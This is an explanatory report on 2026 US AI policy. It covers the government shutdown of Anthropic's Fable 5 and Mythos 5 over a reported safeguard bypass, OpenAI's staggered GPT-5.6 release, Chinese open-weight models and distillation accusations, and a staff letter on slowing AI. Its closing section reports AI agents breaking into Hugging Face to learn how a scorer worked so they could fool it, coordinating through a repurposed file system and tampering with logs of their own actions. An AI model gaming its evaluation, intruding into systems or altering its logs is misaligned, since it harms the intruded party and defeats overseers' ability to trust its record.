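
### June 2026: from voluntary tests to a shutdown

By late spring the White House wanted to examine powerful models before their release, and officials were arguing over how compulsory the tests should be. Trump postponed one order in late May and signed a nearly identical one on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted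 partners, which the government would help choose.

The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). When rivals release new models every few weeks, that difference could decide which company launches first.

The section on frontier models says that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or approval for a new model. But a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control.

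A week later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days earlier, according to people close to the matter cited in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times.

On Wednesday Amodei published his essay, which argued that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported in 2025 were no longer enough and that AI needed something closer to the rules for aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a model that failed, but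 only because of one of these dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the essay would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The proposal would not hurt small start-ups much, since its threshold exempts models trained with little computing power. It would burden Anthropic and its largest rivals, but the burden would be greatest for a challenger just above the threshold.

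At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

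Anthropic sent a technical team to Washington that weekend. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic's foreign Mythos partners still had to wait.

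Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company did and promised in order to settle the matter:

- It trained a new filter to block the reported way past Fable's safeguards, and says that it works in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also stops harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.
- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand.
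- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.

Anthropic called these items commitments rather than conditions, and some of them extended work it was already doing. But four weeks after an order that promised no compulsory approval, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

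### The reported reasons

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Officials feared that hostile actors could use such a method to access the hacking abilities that Fable shares with Mythos. The letter gave no details of the concern, and Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence by that evening.

Anthropic disputes how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same night, the company called the method narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do as much. It later reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had reproduced the results. It also said that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest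 in these conclusions, but they fit the government's later decision to allow the same model back on sale with one improved filter.

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, said that trusted partners had shown Anthropic ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had played them down, leaving the government no real choice. Anthropic does not dispute that Amazon reported a finding, but says it was minor.

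Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic but also builds AI models that compete with Claude. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with officials on the day of the order. People familiar with those conversations said he had raised worries about frontier models in general rather than about Anthropic in particular. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security.

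Amazon's motives are unclear from the known facts. It took its findings to Anthropic first and stood to lose money on its investment, which would be strange if it wanted to hurt a competitor. But it could have expected the government to treat a company that reported problems more favorably. Whatever its motives, a commercial partner with its own models could set off the removal of another company's product without any public process for judging its evidence.

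Many people in the industry suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that Sacks had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Hegseth boasted online that his department had already thrown Anthropic out and that every day proved the decision right. OpenAI's comparable models stayed on sale. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, so the Friday order may have been less sudden than it looked.

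The administration said the order was a security measure unrelated to those quarrels. Within days, an official told the Financial Times that a patch could end the standoff, and it did. A government trying to ruin Anthropic could have kept the controls much longer. The speed of the settlement suggests a real security scare, handled by people who did not trust the company and had no agreed procedure for such cases. Old hostility may still explain why they gave Anthropic 90 minutes rather than a week.

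The shutdown came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed earlier that month to go public. Kahn noted that investors might doubt whether the company could stay at the cutting edge if the government kept singling out its models. The shutdown did have one small benefit for Anthropic, because Fable was expensive to run and the company had planned to include it in paid subscriptions for about two weeks before charging extra. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* pointed out that the government had in effect cut that subsidy short.

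### Did Anthropic talk itself into the ban?

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if "you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe you. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar point about Amodei.

To measure the difference in how Anthropic and OpenAI talk, the Financial Times counted words in official statements, social media posts and articles that the companies and their chief executives published in 2026. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, relayed the figures.

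| | Anthropic and Amodei | OpenAI and Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Words about risk, regulation and safety, per 1,000 words | 5 | 0.6 |
| Uses of "risk" | 336 | 30 |
| Uses of "safeguard" | 121 | 33 |
| Uses of "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 |

At those rates, a 2,000-word post from Anthropic would contain ten such words, and one from OpenAI would contain about one. The gap is too large to come from a few unusual documents, but part of it may reflect what Anthropic had to write about that year. Anthropic had spent the spring announcing thousands of software vulnerabilities. It was also fighting the label "supply chain risk", so its complaints about the Pentagon raised the count unless the newspaper excluded mentions of the label.

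Even a perfect count could not show that the words caused the ban, because that would require evidence of what officials read and how it influenced them. The sequence of events suggests that Amazon's report triggered the ban. Sacks's explanation also contradicts the critics, because he faulted Anthropic for taking a danger too lightly, not for exaggerating it.

OpenAI's experience is a better test than the word count. OpenAI used alarming language about an eighth as often as Anthropic, yet the government restricted its next model within two weeks. A company therefore did not need to talk heavily about risk to be restricted. Such talk may have affected the form of the restriction, since Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, but the Pentagon dispute or OpenAI's better relations with the White House might also explain the difference.

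The figures support the weaker claim that Anthropic made it easier for the Commerce Department to justify an order on national security grounds, because it had spent months telling officials that Mythos-class models mattered to national security. Any company that attempts securitisation runs this risk, since officials who accept the threat may choose a remedy the company never wanted.

Anthropic's objection was not hypocritical. Its statement on 12 June repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei's essay had asked for much the same thing two days earlier. The order met none of those requirements, so it was the kind of action he wanted the law to prevent. But it also shows a risk in his plan, because the officials who wrote the Friday letter might also enforce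 the new law.

### GPT-5.6 waits for Washington

OpenAI had been showing the administration its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the order against Anthropic. On 24 June Altman discussed it with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

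OpenAI agreed to stagger the release. It gave the government the names of its intended customers, and the government responded with feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's own tests had found that the strongest version, Sol, stayed below the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety policy. In trials on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but could not produce a working one. The policy would therefore have allowed a release with safeguards, and the delay came from the US government.

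In its announcement, OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation continued testing into July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after working with the administration and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

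| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Issued an export control order | Made a request |
| When | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Reported reason | A way past Fable's safeguards | Abilities similar to those of Mythos |
| Users in the meantime | None at first, then over 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | Customers whose names the government had seen |
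| Days until general access | 19 | 13 |

The two delays were similar in length, but OpenAI's did much less damage. Its customers did not lose a tool they had built into their work, and the company could describe the wait as cooperation. Early contact with officials had helped OpenAI, though Anthropic had also let the government test Fable before launch and gained little protection from it.

Accounts differed on whether OpenAI had needed permission. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company its approval, while a White House official said that no permission was "required or granted" and pointed to the executive order's ban on licensing. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but refusing was hard because it had just seen Anthropic lose its best product on a Friday evening to an order from the same government.

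Fortune (2026) called the result "essentially a licensing regime" that the government officially denied having. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, complained that the regime had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, a company cannot tell whether officials are holding back its model because of the model's abilities or the company's politics. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted a repeatable process instead, and by July the government was reportedly working with the leading developers on voluntary cybersecurity standards.

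Anthropic had begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, though the first also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, because a jailbreak that yields only what weaker models already offer would score low. An accepted scale could prevent another hasty shutdown, but the companies drafting it all have products that it would be used to judge.

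### An export control for a safety problem

Helen Toner of CSET thought the Commerce Department had chosen a tool "very poorly suited" to its purpose. The government worried that Fable's safeguards could fail, but the order still let American criminals use the model, and the safeguards could fail just as easily for them as for foreign users. The order ended up protecting against both groups only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones and shut off access for everyone.

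The order also shut out allied governments when, as Toner put it, they were supposed to be using these models for cyber defence. The European Commission, which had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing what the directive meant for its citizens. Ball found the policy absurd because the administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping America's best models from the British. Gary Marcus predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American companies would respond to the order by returning to China, which would help the country the administration most wanted to beat.

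There is a case for the officials' use of export law. The executive order gave them no way to stop a release, and Congress had passed no law like the one Amodei proposed. If they sincerely believed that a public model could give attackers Mythos's abilities, they needed something that worked within hours. Export law was available, and it worked. This defence is much weaker after the first few days, once Anthropic had taken the model down and the government could examine the evidence. It also doesn't explain why the letter lacked detail.

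*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model. It warns that businesses might have to track which employees are foreign nationals and which internal tools send requests to a restricted model. A company with engineers in several countries could break the rules without anyone opening Claude if a program it had already installed switched automatically to the newest version of the model.

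The lesson for customers abroad was that "you can't rely on something that could be switched off," as Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, expected buyers to draw the same conclusion about OpenAI and Google. He thought this would help open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, because Washington cannot switch them off.

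## Chinese open-weight models and the campaign against distillation

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 away from everyone in one evening because Anthropic controlled access to every copy. Nobody can recall or monitor an open-weight model once people have their own copies. Users can also remove its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research by Britain's AI Security Institute which found that training on a few dozen examples can remove them within minutes.

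Many customers want open weights because a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps its data private, can adapt the model to its work, and doesn't have to worry that a supplier or a foreign government will switch it off. Researchers can also study the model's workings directly. Open weights push prices down because any cloud company can host the model and compete on price, while a closed developer has to recover its training costs from what it charges.

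Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Chinese models have accounted for at least 30 per cent of the tokens that American companies bought through the marketplace OpenRouter every week since early February, with a peak of 46 per cent. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and tend to choose on price, so these figures probably overstate the Chinese share of overall American AI use. Even so, Chinese models are serious competition for companies that sell only closed models.

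### How distillation works

To distil a rival's model, a developer buys access to it, sends it a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can also ask for the reasoning behind each answer and train on that. It can use the rival's model to grade its own model's attempts, so that training rewards the attempts that score highly, or to write thousands of practice tasks. Frontier developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is about distilling another developer's model without permission.

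The weights never leave the owner's servers, so the distiller gets only the outputs it requests. Even the White House, in its memo accusing Chinese companies of distillation, accepted that they could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A distilled model may do well on popular benchmarks but worse on unusual tasks. It also may not inherit the original's refusals, since a distiller has little reason to collect them, although the distiller could add its own safeguards.

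Distillation matters to the argument over chips because it saves computing power. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China to slow the training of powerful models there. A Chinese developer that trains a model on Claude's answers can get further with the chips it has. But it still needs chips for the training, which is why Anthropic thinks distillation makes the controls more important.

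### DeepSeek R1 and the case for chip controls

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model on which R1 was built, for only $5.6 million, and many people concluded that US export controls on chips had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by giving its engineers a reason to work more efficiently.

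Dario Amodei disagreed in an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 trailed the leading American models in ability by the equivalent of a twofold difference in training cost. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth of what those models had cost a year earlier. If one of them had cost $40 million, consistent with his remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions, an eighth would be $5 million, close to the figure that had alarmed investors. On this account, DeepSeek had done good engineering but had not broken the trend, and its model roughly matched American ones seven to ten months older.

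Amodei also pointed to reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, many of which had been legal to sell to China when DeepSeek got them. He thought export controls could never keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, but might keep out the millions needed for AI smarter than almost all humans, which he expected in 2026 or 2027. He feared that if China got those chips, it might use AI to gain military dominance. He denied that the controls were a way to "duck the competition", and described DeepSeek's researchers as curious people who wanted to make useful technology.

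The essay took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models. It predicted that rising training costs would quickly end the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models, but that has not happened. Chinese models were closer to the frontier in mid-2026 than V3 had been, and by then Anthropic was attributing much of this to distillation.

### The accusations of February 2026

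OpenAI made its accusation first. In a memo of 12 February to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, it said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees using intermediaries to hide where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions about the memo, The News reported.

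In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate share | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% | Reasoning, coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
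| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | Coding and use of tools |

That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without breaking any rules. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one narrow skill. It attributed them to particular companies using IP addresses, payment patterns and, in Moonshot's case, account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff.

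The evidence against MiniMax sounds the strongest. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. The case against DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, involves by far the least traffic, at 150,000 exchanges. A small set of well-chosen reasoning examples can be valuable, but that many exchanges are unlikely to explain much of a frontier model's ability. Anthropic did not publish its logs, so outsiders had to take its word for most of this, although it said other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

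Critics replied that Anthropic was in no position to complain. Fortune (2026) covered a debate over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic had itself paid authors a large settlement after building a library of pirated books. The criticism is a fair answer to the moral complaint about stealing, but it does not address the security complaint, because the source of Anthropic's training data makes no difference to the Chinese military. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the accusations as the start of a new round of technology controls prompted by American unease about China's open models.

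In an April memo that named no companies, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science chief, accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Defense One, 2026). The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill that would give the government 180 days to identify those responsible, publish a list of offenders and allow sanctions against them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports the bill, but acknowledges that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies and that nobody had shown publicly how much any Chinese developer depended on distillation. An official assessment would at least have someone other than the targeted companies examine the evidence. In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it.

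### Kimi K3 and the two letters

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of their price. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

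The timing makes that last accusation hard to accept in full. When K3 appeared, Fable had been on general sale for a total of about two and a half weeks, interrupted by the government's shutdown. Moonshot could have used Fable to refine a nearly finished model, and MiniMax's alleged switch within a day suggests that a distiller can move fast. Older Claude models are a more plausible source for any more extensive distillation.

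K3 was also less dangerous than the reaction to it implied, and was a more immediate threat to American companies' sales than to computer networks. British and American government testers jointly found that its hacking abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). They published this finding on 23 July, while officials were still discussing bans on cybersecurity grounds.

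OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that week. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that closed developers stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models, and that critics including David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, saw a risk of regulatory capture. OpenAI, which publishes some open-weight models, replied that China's advances were "not an argument against openness" and that the United States needed a national framework for testing new models quickly.

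Start-ups were the first to organise against a ban. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association sent letters to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios on behalf of nearly 200 companies and founders, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of American companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Nearly half of the start-ups the association surveyed built their products directly on Chinese models. The signatories accepted that China gives its models away as a competitive strategy, and concluded that America needed good open models of its own. They also wanted to keep access to Chinese models and manage the risks with safeguards based on what a model can do and who is using it.

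Larger companies followed two days later with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Its 25 initial signatories, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, argued that open weights spread the benefits of AI and keep customers from depending on one supplier, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised that they defended distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique. According to PPC Land, they accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a problem and wanted the government to address it through targeted legal and commercial measures. The letter never mentions China, as Just Security pointed out, although a Chinese model prompted it.

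Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first, but did so over the weekend, after their absence had made the news. Signing committed them to very little, because the letter did not require signatories to publish anything and its wording left room to sue distillers. OpenAI could therefore sign it without contradicting itself, five months after accusing DeepSeek of distillation. By early August the letter had 235 signatories. Anthropic was the most prominent company that still refused to sign.

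### Anthropic's three demands

Amodei explained the refusal on 27 July, the day Moonshot put K3's weights online. In a post for Anthropic, he wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent that, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. He also worried about criminals or terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argued that open weights make this harder to prevent, but that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban would protect American AI companies from competition,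 which he said had never been his goal.

He asked for three other things:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and workarounds.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, with exemptions for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities.

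He also rejected the letter's suggestion that open access favours defenders. In biology, he feared it would favour attackers, who might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine campaign takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt (2026), the technology blog he founded, that the second demand revealed Amodei's commercial motive. He reasoned that safety tests catch a dangerous model however its developer trained it, so a campaign against distillation would add nothing to safety and would only hold back cheaper competitors. He also thought that compulsory testing could become a formality that only the largest companies could afford, and that Anthropic treated "crying wolf" as a marketing strategy.

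Masnick's point about distillation holds for misuse by criminals, but Amodei had proposed the measure mainly against the Chinese state, and testing before public release would not cover a model that China never released. How much the measure would help against the Chinese state depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on distillation, and most of the public evidence on that comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. The complaint about testing costs applies mainly to challengers just above the threshold, as it did with Amodei's June proposal.

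China's state-run press made the commercial argument more bluntly. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) accused Amodei of using security rhetoric to protect a closed-source monopoly. It stressed that American companies also distil models, and that Washington had published no evidence of Chinese companies illegally extracting proprietary weights or data. The first point is true of distillation in general. The second does not address the American companies' accusation that their rivals had collected outputs through fake accounts, since distillation needs no access to the weights. China Daily did not say whether those accounts existed.

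Amodei's remark about protection is good evidence against the crudest version of the charge, because a company that wanted a ban for commercial reasons would hardly announce that a ban would be useless for security and good for its sales. Refusing to sign also brought Anthropic a week of hostile coverage that Google and OpenAI avoided by signing. But all three of Amodei's demands would help Anthropic. Fewer chips and less distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and compulsory tests would be hardest on developers that publish weights, because the tests would have to account for users removing the safeguards.

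Its opponents had just as much at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, wherever they are hosted, and Amodei's first demand would close a large market to it. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers. Amazon had also invested in Anthropic and signed anyway, which suggests that it expects to earn money whichever kind of model wins. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models. Many of the start-ups had built products on Chinese models and would have had to rebuild them. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026), which described K3 running on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips, appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Almost nobody in the July debate argued against their own commercial interest, so it is more useful to ask which claims a neutral party had tested. The clearest case is the joint British and American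 evaluation of K3, which supported neither an urgent ban nor the view that K3 had caught up in every respect.

### What governments did next

The administration backed away from a ban. The Decoder, relaying the New York Times, reported that officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After the outcry, it reported, they turned to making American models more competitive. In early August the government's new framework for testing powerful models before release left the treatment of Chinese models to separate negotiations, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials still had other options, including a 2025 proposal to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

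The government also held back for diplomatic and practical reasons. The White House had earlier declined to blacklist DeepSeek because it did not want to raise tensions with China, TechRadar reported. Tom's Hardware noted that a ban on files anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce.

Chips were easier to restrict. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, effective immediately. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. The rule tries to stop this in two ways, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil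 need additional licences, because the department thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted.

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators were working on bills to track chips and make allies match American restrictions.

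So Amodei got part of his first demand. The November rule doesn't cover distillation, since a Chinese developer that queries Claude through a reseller is using Anthropic's chips, not renting its own. The rule also leaves Americans free to download Chinese models. Testing before release remained voluntary under the August framework. The distillation bill still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the president after it left committee in April.

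### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend on what people measure.

| Who estimated it, and when | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Open-weight and best closed models, various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 and leading American models | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
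| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and best public closed models | about 3 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and best public closed models | about 6 months |

The 2024 figures come from *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka worked out the latest figures from general benchmark scores. They exclude models that developers have built but not released. Distilled models may also perform better on benchmarks than in use, so the actual lag could be longer than three months.

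Even so, open-weight models are about half as far behind closed models in general ability as they are in hacking. For everyday work, a business can pay much less for a model about three months behind the best, while an attacker has to wait about six months for a downloadable model that hacks as well as the best public one. This fits the July evaluation of K3, and it means closed developers face commercial pressure before most of the danger arrives. With a restricted model like Mythos, defenders have roughly six or seven months before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

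### Can restricting access make AI less safe?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's federal district, expects that if governments restrict open models and offer nothing in their place, people will turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can check what they are doing. Poorer countries would lose most, because few of them can train a model of their own. In 2024 only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and 30 of them offered the kind of chips AI needs.

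His evidence is suggestive but indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, so controls create a black market. That doesn't show that China would have had fewer chips without the controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. This shows that people get round bans, but the survey didn't measure whether the bans did more harm than good.

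Gomes also points out that safety training can be undone in closed models as well as open ones. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through the company's own service for customising models. But OpenAI could respond by monitoring, changing or closing that service, while the publisher of an open model has no such remedy.

The best example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. When the company's staff asked leading American closed models to help analyse the attack, safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. A ban on Chinese models would have removed that tool without stopping the intruder, which was an OpenAI system. Programmes that give vetted defenders access to less restricted closed models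 could fill the gap, but only for those who sign up before they need access.

All this counts against a ban on use by law-abiding companies, which Amodei also opposed, but it is a weaker argument against testing the most capable models before anyone publishes their weights. Özcan and colleagues favour such testing and would let developers open a model only once they had good evidence that its risks were manageable. They observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. When they wrote in mid-2025, open weights had caused no widespread catastrophe. That is reassuring about the models of that time, but it is little evidence about the safety of a model that could help design a pandemic virus.

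A compulsory test would still effectively ban any open model that failed it. If safeguards remain as easy to remove as they are now, every open model above some level of ability might fail, whatever its developer did. Amodei hopes that new training methods will change this, and cites research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. He also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. Until it does, an American law could stop Meta or OpenAI, but not Moonshot, from publishing a dangerous model, and American users who wanted an open model would have even more reason to choose a Chinese one.

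## The call by US developers to slow the frontier, September 2026

On 28 July 2026, the day after Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic would not sign the letter on open weights, employees of the leading developers published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324.

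The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a rough count that puts the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Staff of Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, were conspicuously absent.

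Endorsing the letter required little of the companies, because it concerned only a future option. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter understated the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

### The attack on Hugging Face

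A week before the letter, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were copies of an unreleased research prototype and of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had set them to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems whose designers suspected that some were impossible. OpenAI gave the agents far more computing time than its customers get and left out the safeguards it uses in its products.

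The agents turned an internal file-sharing system into a message board. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, found that 1,200 agents posted 70,000 messages there and about 700 of them later joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the problems as intended, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

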